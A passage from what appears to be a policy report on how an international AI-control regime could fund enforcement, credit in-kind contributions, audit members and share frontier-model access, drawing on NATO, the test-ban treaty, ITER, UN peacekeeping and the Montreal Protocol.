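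Geography supports the same conclusion. Lithuania and Belgium made the same promise, and the same American president pressed them to keep it, but Lithuania, which borders Russia, spends well over twice the share of its GDP on defence that Belgium does.

But the pledge probably did affect countries farther from Russia. Even in the revised 2025 figures, ICDS counts 12 members that only just exceeded 2%. Fear of Russia might lead a government to spend 1.7% or 2.6%, but it doesn't explain why so many stopped just above the agreed number.

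The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. Trump pressed the allies during his first term, when their spending grew much more slowly than it did after 2022. DW reports that their spending rose by more than 19% in both 2024 and 2025, so the rapid growth began before he returned to office in January 2025 and before the Hague summit. But his demands may have kept spending growing quickly, and they probably helped bring about the 5% target.

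In September 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that American pressure "appears to be working", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift*. Colby helps apply that pressure, so he has an interest in calling it a success.

### An American threat to cut the common budget

In June 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to cut American payments to NATO's common budgets if other members did not spend more on their own forces. He said that "our dues contributions will go down" if allies were slow to spend (Cook 2026, *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*). Those dues come to roughly $790 million in 2026, according to an AFP report in the Kyiv Post.

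Cutting NATO's common budgets would be a poor way to punish members that spend too little on defence, because it would affect a command structure that serves Poland, which spends 4.68% of GDP on defence, as much as Belgium, which spends 2%. The threat is also fairly weak. If the United States paid nothing in 2027, the other members could replace its share by increasing their payments by 17.5%, or about €970 million in total, a small part of the roughly $634 billion they are spending on defence this year.

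Hegseth also announced a review that would make the presence of American troops in Europe depend on the allies' performance. Troops are a better benefit to withhold, because the United States can withdraw them from a country that spends too little and keep them in one that spends enough. It has about 80,000 in Europe, though Congress has restricted the administration from going below 76,000 without consulting allies and taking steps to limit the risks.

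Besides spending, the review covers American access to bases and airspace, which some allies had restricted during the war in Iran. According to The Straits Times, allied governments received a questionnaire meant to assess their loyalty to the president's policies as well as their military contributions. A government that expected to lose American troops over its stance on Iran would have less reason to meet its spending target, just as arbitrary cut-offs make access to American models a weaker incentive. Rachel Ellehuus, the head of the think tank RUSI and a former American adviser at NATO, called Hegseth's approach "protection racket framing".

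Washington had planned to present the review by 1 December, but told its allies in November that it would miss the deadline, according to LB.ua's *США відклали перегляд своєї військової присутності в Європі* (2026). It gave no new date. One reason for the delay was that American officials were still considering the forces the allies had offered in place of American ones.

### What an AI regime should pool

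An AI regime should pay for its inspectors, laboratories and shared monitoring from a common budget. Every member needs the same answer about whether a data centre is running a prohibited training job, and one laboratory examining seized chips would cost less than thirty doing the same work. Members would also find it easier to trust jointly paid inspectors than a government's own staff, who might hesitate to report a company their ministers wanted to protect.

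Customs, licensing and policing should stay with national governments, because officers need legal powers to open a container or arrest a smuggler. National spending targets suit this work better than a common budget.

NATO pools less than 0.4% of its members' defence spending, but that is a poor guide to how much an AI regime should pool. Most military spending pays for national armies, whereas much of the work of enforcing AI limits is finding out what others are doing. Adopting NATO's consensus rule would also be dangerous, because a member that suspected inspectors were about to visit its hidden data centre could block their budget. The treaty could prevent this by keeping the previous year's budget in force until members agreed on a new one.

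### How a government could meet a target on paper

Suppose the members of an AI regime promise to spend 0.02% of GDP on enforcement. A country with a GDP of $500 billion would owe $100 million a year. Suppose it already spends $80 million on an agency that protects government computers from hackers. If it relabels that spending as AI enforcement and gives its customs service another $20 million, it can report that it has met the target. If ten such countries did this, they would report $1 billion of enforcement spending, of which only $200 million would be new.

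NATO's 1.5% category has a similar weakness. Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) describes the alliance's four-page definition as vague. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 members are expected to reach 1.5% in 2026, nine years early, while only five are expected to reach the 3.5% for core defence. Governments were already protecting infrastructure and computer networks before the pledge, so some could probably reach 1.5% without doing much more. That would be within the rules but add little to the alliance's defences.

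The definition of core defence is stricter in some respects. Spending on police forces counts only in proportion to the officers who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad in support of an army. An AI regime could likewise count only the part of a cyber agency's budget that pays for finding undeclared data centres or tracing illegal computing work. If that part were 10% of the budget in the example, $8 million would count instead of $80 million, and the country would have to spend another $72 million to meet its target.

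Even a detailed definition of what counts toward a target can include spending of little use to the group. NATO counts retired soldiers' pensions, so a member can move closer to its target by raising pensions without adding to its forces.

The regime could instead count only increases over what each country spent in a particular year. A country would then gain nothing by relabelling its cyber agency's existing budget. But this would be unfair to countries that started enforcing early, and a government that knew which year would be used could cut its spending beforehand.

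Combining the spending target with a test of results, as NATO does with its capability targets, would be a better safeguard. For example, a member might have to spend its $100 million and also answer 90% of reports about smuggled chips within 60 days. A government that merely relabelled its cyber budget would probably fail the second requirement.

The regime should also wait for audited accounts before renewing a member's access to AI. If NATO had given a similar reward in March 2026 based on the figures it had then, Albania, Slovenia and Czechia would all have received it.

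## Counting contributions in kind

A country with a busy port might offer to search containers for smuggled chips instead of paying its full dues to an AI regime. The search would be an in-kind contribution, which is staff, equipment, services or action that a member supplies in place of money. If the regime agrees, it has to decide how much to reduce the country's dues. If the reduction is too small, the country has no reason to search, and if it is too large, the regime may be unable to pay its own inspectors.

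### What members could offer

| Contribution | What other members can observe | How to price it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on loan | Days worked and reports filed | A daily rate |
| Customs checks | Containers opened, with photographs and seal numbers | A price per check |
| Export-licensing staff | Applications decided, and the files on a sample of them | A price per application |
| A building for a verification laboratory | The building and its running costs | Local rent plus agreed running costs |
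| Secure data-centre space | Electricity and computing time, from meters | The market price of similar space |
| Intelligence | Tips that inspectors later confirm | No market price |
| Sales given up by makers of chips and chipmaking machines | The refused licence, but not the profit lost | No reliable price |

Buildings and data-centre space are the easiest contributions to price because private companies rent out similar space. Customs and licensing work is easy to count, but its quality is hard to judge. An officer can open a container and barely look inside, and a licensing office that approves everything will decide more applications than a careful one.

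### The test-ban treaty's discount on dues

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of stations to detect them. Host states own and run the stations, and members share the treaty organisation's costs according to the UN scale. Under Article IV (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996), a state can pay to build or upgrade a station itself and have its dues reduced in return. The reduction cannot exceed 50% of its dues for the year, but the state can spread it over several years or, if the treaty's Executive Council agrees, share it with another state.

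A state that owes $10 million a year and spends $12 million on a station could deduct $5 million from its dues in each of the first two years and $2 million in the third. The organisation would still receive $5 million, $5 million and $8 million in cash over those three years. The state and the organisation would settle the details in a written agreement, which the treaty's governing bodies must approve.

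The treaty also rewards states with influence. At least a third of each region's seats on the Executive Council go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, and the region can also consider how many monitoring stations each state has. An AI regime could reward states that host laboratories in the same way, at no cost to its budget.

The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force, almost 30 years after it opened for signature. Article IV is therefore weak evidence of how well such discounts work, though it does show what negotiators would accept.

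### ITER's agreed values for components

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Members contribute mostly finished components. When they negotiated the founding agreement, they also agreed on the estimated value of the work, how to share the cost and who would make what, as documents listed by the European Commission show.

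The ITER Organization, which runs the project, values each package of components in its own currency, the ITER Unit of Account. It does this because exchange rates, wages and material prices can change a great deal over ten years of construction. Members claim credit on a standard form and earn it in stages as the work progresses.

The credit depends on the agreed value, not on what the member spent. If two countries each make a part valued at 100 units, both get 100, even if one spent twice as much. A member therefore keeps any savings and pays for its own overruns, which gives it a reason to control costs. The organisation adjusts the values every year for changes in what it has asked members to make, so that a member does not have to pay for somebody else's new design.

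But agreed values do little to make members deliver on time. The reactor's vacuum vessel is a steel chamber built in sections by South Korea and Europe. Europe delivered the first of its five sections in October 2024, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The members had planned to switch the machine on in 2025, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 instead. Faulty components that needed repair, the pandemic and the novelty of the machine all contributed to the delay, so in-kind supply was not the only cause.

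Waiting is expensive because the central organisation has to keep paying its staff. In 2024 it employed 1,057 people at a cost of €190 million. It received €386 million in cash that year and €216 million in kind, so a project can need a lot of money even when its members supply most of the parts.

Most AI enforcement work would not need close coordination, since officers in one port can search containers even if a search in another port is late. Chip records are an exception, because if one country sends its customs records six months late, or in a format nobody else can read, other members cannot tell whether a missing chip has left through that country's ports. The regime could reduce the credit for records by a tenth for each month of delay.

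### How the UN pays for soldiers and trucks

Countries lend the UN soldiers, police and equipment for peacekeeping, and the UN pays them back in cash. They still owe their full dues.

The UN pays the same amount for every soldier, whatever his country spends on him. The rate has been $1,448 a month since July 2022, according to the UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 29th plenary meeting* (2026), so a battalion of 800 would bring in about $13.9 million a year. The UN surveys contributors' costs every four years (United Nations, 2024), and the General Assembly then sets the rate. The latest survey covered ten countries, including Bangladesh, India and Rwanda, and found an average cost of $1,474.68. In June 2026 the Assembly's budget committee approved an updated single rate, the UN reported. A single rate is simple to run, but countries with low wages may profit from it while those with high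 wages lose money.

For equipment, the UN and the contributor sign a memorandum listing what the contributor will bring. UN staff check that each item has arrived and works, and the UN then pays a standard rate for it. The rate is higher under a "wet lease", in which the contributor also maintains the equipment (United Nations, 2014). If an item has no standard rate, the UN starts from the value the contributor certifies and looks for rates it has already set for similar items (United Nations, 2025).

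Experts from member states review the equipment rates every three years. In January 2026 they agreed on a 1.58% increase, recorded in the United Nations' *Rates of Reimbursement* (2026). They work from cost figures that governments supply, and only 23 governments supplied figures for this review. A government that lends equipment gains from higher rates, so it has a reason to report high costs, though governments that mainly pay have a reason to question those costs.

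Paying for working equipment does not ensure that anyone uses it. The United Nations' *Linking Reimbursement of Major Equipment to Usage* (2025) points out that contributors are paid as much for a truck parked all month as for one driven every day, although the second costs more to maintain. It proposed paying 50% of the rate for a support vehicle that goes unused in a month, 60% for one driven up to 25 kilometres, 90% up to 250, 100% up to 500 and 105% beyond that. According to the Secretary-General's February 2026 report, experts agreed in January to link payment to use for most support vehicles and for main generators. They added a safeguard for equipment that stands idle through no fault of the contributor.

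Bands like these can encourage pointless work. A driver who has covered 24 kilometres could raise the payment for the truck by half by driving around the camp twice more. Measuring use also costs money. According to the study, fitting trackers to 6,500 vehicles would cost $6.9 million, or more than $1,000 each, and the new system was not expected to start before July 2029.

The UN also pays late. At the end of April 2026 it owed contributors $483 million for equipment in active missions because other members had not paid their dues, so the contributors were in effect lending it the money. A discount on dues avoids this problem because the contributor pays less to begin with. But a discount can't be larger than the dues, so it isn't enough for a country that does a lot of work and owes little. Ethiopia would owe only $100,000 towards a $1 billion AI budget on the UN scale, so a regime that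 wanted $5 million of customs work from Ethiopia would have to pay for most of it in cash.

### Intelligence, lost sales and work that members would do anyway

A regime cannot audit the hours that an intelligence service claims, but it could pay a fixed sum when a tip leads inspectors to an undeclared data centre. The inspectors can confirm that the building is full of chips without learning who told the service about it. However, a service that searched well and found nothing would receive nothing, and a service might keep quiet to protect a valuable source. The test-ban treaty lets states use evidence from their own satellites and sensors to request an inspection, but it discounts their dues only for monitoring stations.

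A government can overstate lost sales much more easily than the cost of a laboratory. Suppose a chipmaker loses a $100 million order because its government refuses the licence. If the chips cost $40 million to make, the company loses at most $60 million in profit. If another customer buys the same chips for $95 million, the company loses only $5 million. The government could still report $100 million. Buyers could also inflate the claim, at no cost to themselves, by placing large orders that they expect the government to refuse.

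The regime should therefore give no credit against dues for lost sales. But an exporter that refuses a profitable order may bear the largest cost of any member. The other members could agree in advance to pay it a fixed yearly sum, regardless of how many orders it claimed to have refused, and stop paying if audits found its chips in forbidden places.

Governments may also claim credit for work they would have done without the regime. Customs officers already open containers to look for drugs, and a photograph of an open container does not show what they were looking for. Under the test-ban treaty, the organisation pays to upgrade auxiliary seismic stations and to authenticate and send their data, while the host country covers ordinary running costs. An AI regime could likewise pay for a scanner that detects chips and for any extra searches it orders, while the port's government pays the officers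 it already employs.

### A ledger for three members

Suppose three members together owe a regime $200 million a year. The regime needs at least $150 million of this in cash for its laboratory, computers and salaries.

- The rich state owes $100 million. It lends 40 inspectors, at a cost to itself of $12 million.
- The chipmaking state owes $60 million. Its licensing office decides 2,000 applications at a cost of $10 million, and it claims another $150 million for lost sales.
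- The port state owes $40 million. Its officers check 30,000 containers at a cost of $9 million.

If the regime credits contributions at cost, it accepts these figures. If it uses agreed unit prices, it credits $200,000 per inspector, $4,000 per application and $500 per container, and nothing for lost sales.

Credit by results multiplies each member's credit at agreed prices by its score in an outside test. Auditors accept 90% of the inspectors' reports. They find 95% of a sample of the chipmaking state's exports at the locations listed in the export papers. They also hide 100 test packages in containers bound for the port, and its officers find 60.

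| Cash owed after credit ($ million) | At cost | At agreed prices | By results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | 88 | 92 | 92.8 |
| Chipmaking state | −100 | 52 | 52.4 |
| Port state | 31 | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 19 | 169 | 176.2 |

If the regime credited contributions at cost, it would owe the chipmaking state $100 million and have $19 million left, far less than it needs. A cap of 50% of dues, as in the test-ban treaty, would limit that state's credit to $30 million. The regime would then have $149 million, just short of what it needs, and the chipmaking state would have halved its bill with a claim for lost sales that nobody could check. Without that claim, credit at cost would leave the regime with $169 million, the same as agreed prices would, but the port state would pay $6 million more.

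Agreed prices reward the port state for keeping its costs low. It spends $300 on each check and receives $500, so it gains $6 million over the year from 30,000 checks. It would gain as much by checking only containers of bananas, and it has no reason to buy better scanners.

Suppose new scanners would cost the port state $3 million a year and raise the share of test packages it finds from 60% to 90%. Under credit by results, its credit would rise by $4.5 million, from $9 million to $13.5 million, which would more than cover the cost. Under agreed prices, it would lose the $3 million. Under credit at cost, it would get the $3 million back even if the scanners found nothing.

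Results also depend on luck. With 100 test packages, a port that finds 60% on average could easily score ten points higher or lower, which would change its credit by $1.5 million. With only ten packages, the score would mean very little. A regime could reduce the effect of luck by averaging scores over three years, or by paying most of the credit at agreed prices and the rest by results.

### Rules for giving credit

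**The budget should determine the minimum cash share.** The regime above needs 75% of its income in cash, so each member should be allowed to pay at most 25% of its dues in kind. A 50% cap could leave the regime with only $100 million in cash if every member used the full allowance. Under the 25% cap, the port state's credit at agreed prices would fall from $15 million to $10 million. It could carry the other $5 million forward or transfer it to a member below its own cap. But if the port state did this much work every year, the unused credit would keep growing, and the regime would have to order fewer checks or pay cash for the extra ones.

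**Members should agree on prices and quantities before the work starts.** They could set a price list every three years, as the UN does for equipment, and the regime would credit only work it had ordered. If it later asked for more thorough searches, it should raise the price, as ITER does when a design changes.

**Outsiders should audit the work.** The auditors should not work for the member's government and should choose which records and containers to examine. Claims also need a deadline, because old work is hard to check. The UN's experts proposed 12 months for several kinds of claim. Auditors should look for double counting, such as a port state using the same $9 million both to reduce its dues and to meet a national spending target.

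Credit for contributions in kind should only reduce a member's bill, not excuse it from its duties. For example, a chipmaking state that sells to a forbidden buyer has still failed in its duty, no matter how many inspectors it has lent.

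## Bringing in reluctant and poorer states: the Montreal Protocol

A discount on dues gives a state that owes almost nothing little reason to help. To get such a state to search containers for chips, a regime can pay for the work or make the state worse off if it stays outside. The Montreal Protocol used both methods. Governments agreed on it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, spray cans and foam. The treaty now has 198 parties, and 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been removed under it, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

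### Trade bans in stages

Article 4 bans trade in the controlled substances with states that have not joined the protocol. The parties added substances over time, as the current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* shows.

| Substances | Ban on imports from non-parties | Ban on exports to them |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs, and halons for fire extinguishers | 1990 | 1993 |
| Other CFCs and two solvents | Within a year of the rule taking effect | A year after the rule took effect |
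| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Within a year of the rule taking effect | A year after the rule took effect |
| HCFCs, which replaced CFCs for a time | 2004 | 2004 |
| HFCs, a later replacement | When the rule takes effect, in 2033 | When the rule takes effect, in 2033 |

The 1987 version of the protocol (Ozone Secretariat) barred only its developing-country members from exporting controlled substances to non-members. The treaty limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 richer members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member had to count all 100 against its limit. An AI regime could copy this by counting chips sold to non-members against the seller's cap on computing power.

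The parties also agreed to list goods that contain the substances, such as fridges, which customs officers can test for CFCs, and to ban imports of them from countries outside the protocol. They considered a further ban on goods made with the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues suggest, on goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, would run into the same difficulty, because inspecting a car part, for example, would not show which AI model its designer used.

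The Protocol also treats a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular substance as a non-party for that substance, so a state that joins the treaty but ignores the amendments risks its trade. A non-party may trade freely if the other states find that it meets the limits and has reported its data. An AI regime would need a similar exception for Taiwan, which makes advanced chips but might be unable to join.

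### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person each year. At that rate, the roughly two billion people of China and India could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world consumed in 1986. Neither country signed in 1987. Both wanted money before they joined, arguing that richer countries had caused the damage and that poorer ones would otherwise have to pay those countries to repair it.

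In early 1990, Brazil, China, Egypt and India told a working group that they could have tentative cost estimates ready by June, according to the Ozone Secretariat. One delegation wanted any assistance to come from the World Bank's existing money. For countries that relied on the Bank, this could have meant paying for new fridge factories out of loans for roads and schools. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), put to the London meeting that June, required new money instead, and the parties accepted that principle. They set up the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

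The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a fridge factory spends $3 million on machinery that works without CFCs, but would have spent $1 million anyway to replace worn-out equipment, the incremental cost is $2 million. Agreement matters because a government that expects to be repaid has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

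Developed countries pay into the Fund according to the UN scale of assessments, and may make some contributions in kind. If the parties cannot reach consensus on a decision about the Fund, they need a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls this equal voting power an almost revolutionary precedent in relations between rich and poor countries. Recipients could therefore block a change in the terms after joining, which members outside the Executive Council could not do under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

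The recipients got another safeguard. The text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) states that their ability to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received enough of this help may notify the other parties, and nobody can start proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the problem.

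The Fund had provided over $3 billion by 2014, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. In July 2026 its committee approved another $111 million, including projects in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). But the donors are becoming less generous. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money, and the rest is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the agreed sum is about 57% of the lowest estimate.

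### Whether trade bans or cheap substitutes brought states in

Barrett argued most fully in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* that the trade bans made joining self-reinforcing. In a simple example of how this works, ten states trade with one another, and each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side. A state that joins the treaty loses 3 more than it gains from its own cuts, and members stop trading with outsiders.

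If five others have joined, a state that stays out loses 5. If it joined, it would lose 3 plus its trade with the four remaining outsiders, or 7, so it stays out. If seven others have joined, it would lose 7 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it joins, and the last two states have even more reason to follow. The same penalty can therefore support either a treaty that includes every state or no treaty.

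The negotiators had to attract enough members to make joining worthwhile for the rest. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. In the example, a treaty that took effect only once eight states had ratified it would let each of them sign without fear of being bound alongside only one other member.

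Barrett's argument depends on states losing more from the trade ban than from joining, and on enough states joining at the start. Members must also want to carry out the ban when a state stays out. Barrett thought they would, because factories making CFCs could otherwise move to non-members, which would undo the members' cuts and take business from their companies. By contrast, a supplier of AI access usually loses money by carrying out its threat. Barrett also thought that paying poorer countries made the bans easier to defend as fair.

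The rival explanation is that most states had little reason to free ride. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had come to support international controls and expected to sell the substitutes. A government with estimates like these would cut CFCs even if it faced no threat of trade restrictions.

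Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each acted in its own interest. Since the trade bans had not yet started, this supports the rival explanation for the rich countries that moved first. That explanation fits the later members less well. South Korea exported fridges and cars, so it had much to lose from a ban on goods containing CFCs, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join but still cut its CFC consumption, which makes sense if it wanted to keep its trade.

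China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol while it had trade bans but joined after funding was added, so the threat of the bans was not enough by itself. But they joined just before the 1993 export ban, so it is impossible to know whether the money would have been enough without the bans.

The later agreement on HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases but do not harm the ozone layer, offers a partial test. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs. The trade bans do not begin until 2033, yet 176 of the 198 parties have already ratified the amendment, allAfrica reports. States evidently do not need a ban in force before they join, but they may be reacting to the coming ban, since a company building an air-conditioner factory today will want to export from it after 2033.

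On balance, the health benefits and cheap substitutes probably explain why the rich countries acted, while the trade bans and the Fund explain why almost no country stayed out. It would be unwise to expect the same result from an AI regime that copied only the trade bans.

### Russia and its neighbours miss the deadline

The 1987 treaty left the parties to decide at later meetings how to handle non-compliance, and they adopted a full procedure in 1992. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can raise a suspected breach, and a state can report itself. A committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response to the meeting of all parties. It can recommend help, a formal caution, or the suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and receive funding.

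In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned that they might miss the 1996 deadline for developed countries to end CFC consumption. The Soviet economy had collapsed, but the treaty did not class Russia as a developing country, so it was not eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund. The parties supported aid from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, but tied it to Russia's reporting and progress. They also limited Russia's exports of ozone-depleting substances mainly to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the limits, but it stayed in the treaty and kept working with its compliance committee. Foreign donors helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories, and it stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

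Stricter treatment might have done more harm. If the parties had cut Russia off completely, they would have lost its data and much of their influence over its factories. But leniency also helped smugglers. CFCs were still legal in developing countries and still made in Russia, and smugglers sold them in rich countries, where the price had risen. In 1997 the parties agreed that every member must license imports and exports of the substances, including recycled ones. A five-year delay would be much more dangerous if the late member were training AI models, because a single prohibited training run could produce the model that the regime was meant to prevent, whereas the ozone layer responds slowly to each year's emissions.

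### The factories that nobody declared

From 2010, countries were supposed to make almost no CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of it had been rising since about 2012, by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and shut down illegal production. Emissions fell back to their pre-2012 level, according to Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed*. The treaty's scientists thought the episode was unlikely to significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery.

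Scientists found the breach because they could measure the gas themselves instead of relying on government reports. Gas released in Shandong mixes into air that anyone can sample in Hawaii. But they took about six years to notice the rise in emissions, and part of the rise was harder to trace because large parts of the world had no suitable monitoring station nearby. The parties imposed no trade penalty on China.

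The case also shows a weakness in paying for performance. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories over about ten years, and it released the money in instalments after outside auditors checked each year's production. The audits covered factories that China had declared, so they could not detect an illegal workshop mixing chemicals elsewhere.

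The parties still have this problem with HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas that escapes during the production of a common refrigerant. Atmospheric measurements show more of it than governments report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties at Kigali encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The treaty's members seem more willing to praise its monitoring than to host or pay for more of it. They also could not agree on further measures against illegal trade.

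AI has no equivalent of the air samples that atmospheric stations use to detect emissions of banned chemicals. A data centre's heavy electricity use and heat may reveal where it is, but not whether it is training a prohibited model or running a search engine. An AI regime would have to combine chip records with inspections, insider tips and intelligence, and it would miss more violations than the atmospheric stations do.

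### What would carry over to AI

Advanced chips are better suited to a trade ban than CFCs were, because they are much harder for an outsider to make. China and India could make their own CFCs, which limited how much an import ban hurt them. However, published or stolen model weights can cross borders without going through customs. A ban on trade with outsiders would therefore limit how much AI they could train and run, but would not deprive them of models that already exist.

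Article 4 also exempts equipment that helps contain or destroy the controlled substances, so parties may sell it to non-parties. An AI regime could similarly let members give non-members tools for securing model weights or finding security flaws, provided the tools would not help train stronger models.

**Demand for frontier AI is growing.** By the early 1990s, customers were abandoning CFCs, so a country had less to gain each year from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, a country that refuses to join an AI regime could gain more each year from selling what the members have agreed not to build, and the regime's penalties would have to grow with those gains. A new refrigerant can replace an old one, but no substitute offers a government everything it might hope for from a more powerful model. The closest substitute is access to models that the regime considers safe, which is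 another reason to include access in the bargain.

**A fund for AI enforcement could not promise its donors that the payments would eventually end.** The Montreal Protocol's Fund mostly pays to convert or close factories, and a factory that has changed its machinery rarely needs paying again. The treaty's experts expect the funding needed to fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033–2035, according to allAfrica. Customs searches and investigations, by contrast, have to be repeated every year, and cheaper training methods would make them harder.

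The regime could pay states for customs officers, chip scanners and licensing staff, rather than for data centres they agree not to build. If it paid for unbuilt data centres, any government could announce one and ask for compensation. A UN carbon-credit scheme had a similar problem in the 2000s, when it rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant. Some factories appear to have made more refrigerant so that they had more of the gas to destroy. Paying for enforcement creates less of this temptation, and it leaves the country with an ability to enforce the limits that it did not have before.

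### A payment that falls due after the check

Suppose a poorer state with a busy port would have to spend $6 million a year searching containers and investigating reports of smuggled chips. It would have spent $1 million anyway on ordinary customs work, so the incremental cost is $5 million. The regime lends it the scanners, which spares it a large purchase. But the state will be paid only after auditors have checked the year's work, and borrowing $5 million until then costs it another $0.5 million. The payment therefore has to cover $5.5 million.

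No audit is perfect. Let h be the chance that a state which does the work passes the check, and s the chance that a state which does not do it passes anyway. If the payment is P and the cost is c, a state that does the work can expect hP − c, and a state that shirks can expect sP. Doing the work is at least as good when

P ≥ c ÷ (h − s).

| Quality of the audit | h | s | Lowest payment ($ million) |
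|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.90 | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.1 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0 | 5.5 |

Replacing the rough audit with the careful one lowers the payment by about $1.8 million, so the regime could spend nearly that much on better auditing and still save money. The calculation leaves out the state's own gain in safety, which is probably small for a single port.

The state also has to believe that the money will arrive. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the donors will not pay, the careful audit's $6.1 million would have to rise to $7.6 million. That fear would be reasonable, given how late the UN receives its dues and how far the Multilateral Fund's latest budget fell short. Donors could remove most of the fear by depositing the money with a bank before the year begins, with instructions to release it when the auditors approve the work. The treaty could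 also suspend the state's duty to search the port in any year when the deposit was missing, much as the Montreal Protocol protects developing countries whose funding falls short. Donors would then have a reason to make the deposit, because the port would go unsearched without it.

The payment can be smaller if the state also has access to AI that it values. Suppose a state that failed the audit would lose a year's access worth $2 million as well as the payment. A payment of $6.1 million would then put $8.1 million at stake, which is enough to make the work worthwhile even under the rough audit. The access alone would be worth far less than the searches cost. Under the careful audit, having $6.1 million at stake would be enough, so a regime could try to save money by paying only $4.1 million. But the state would then be more than $1 million short in cash every year, because it could not use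 access to AI to pay its customs officers.

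## Building a consortium that shares frontier access

A port state that searches containers in return for AI access would still depend on one supplier. In June 2026 the American government cut off every foreigner's access to two models, without accusing any ally of failing in its duties. One possible remedy is for several states to own a model together. Each would have a right to use the model as long as it met its obligations, and no single government should be able to take that right away. Whether this works depends on where the computers are, whose laws the operator must obey and who holds the weights.

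### Five designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the strictest proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Only one secure facility in the world would be allowed to train models above a suggested cap of 10²⁴ operations. Members would make cloud companies block larger training runs, check that other members did the same, and refuse AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. In return, they would share the facility's results. The first would probably be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country but, for the same reason, are hard to withhold from a member that breaks the rules.

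The Frontier AI Collaborative described by Ho and colleagues could pool money from governments and aid programmes, buy access from existing developers instead of training its own models, and set prices that poorer countries could afford. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does something similar when it negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership as a reward for joining a regime that regulates AI. They worry most that a broad coalition could not control powerful models without also spreading dangerous ones.

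Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies build frontier models together. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that paid more got earlier access and more technology. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. The project could run the model centrally and give members API access, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. He likens the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. But unlike nuclear fuel, weights don't run out, so a member that broke its commitments could keep using its copy.

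Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detail, including a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments, including China's, and large companies could buy shares. Shareholders would receive profits, and member states would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations.

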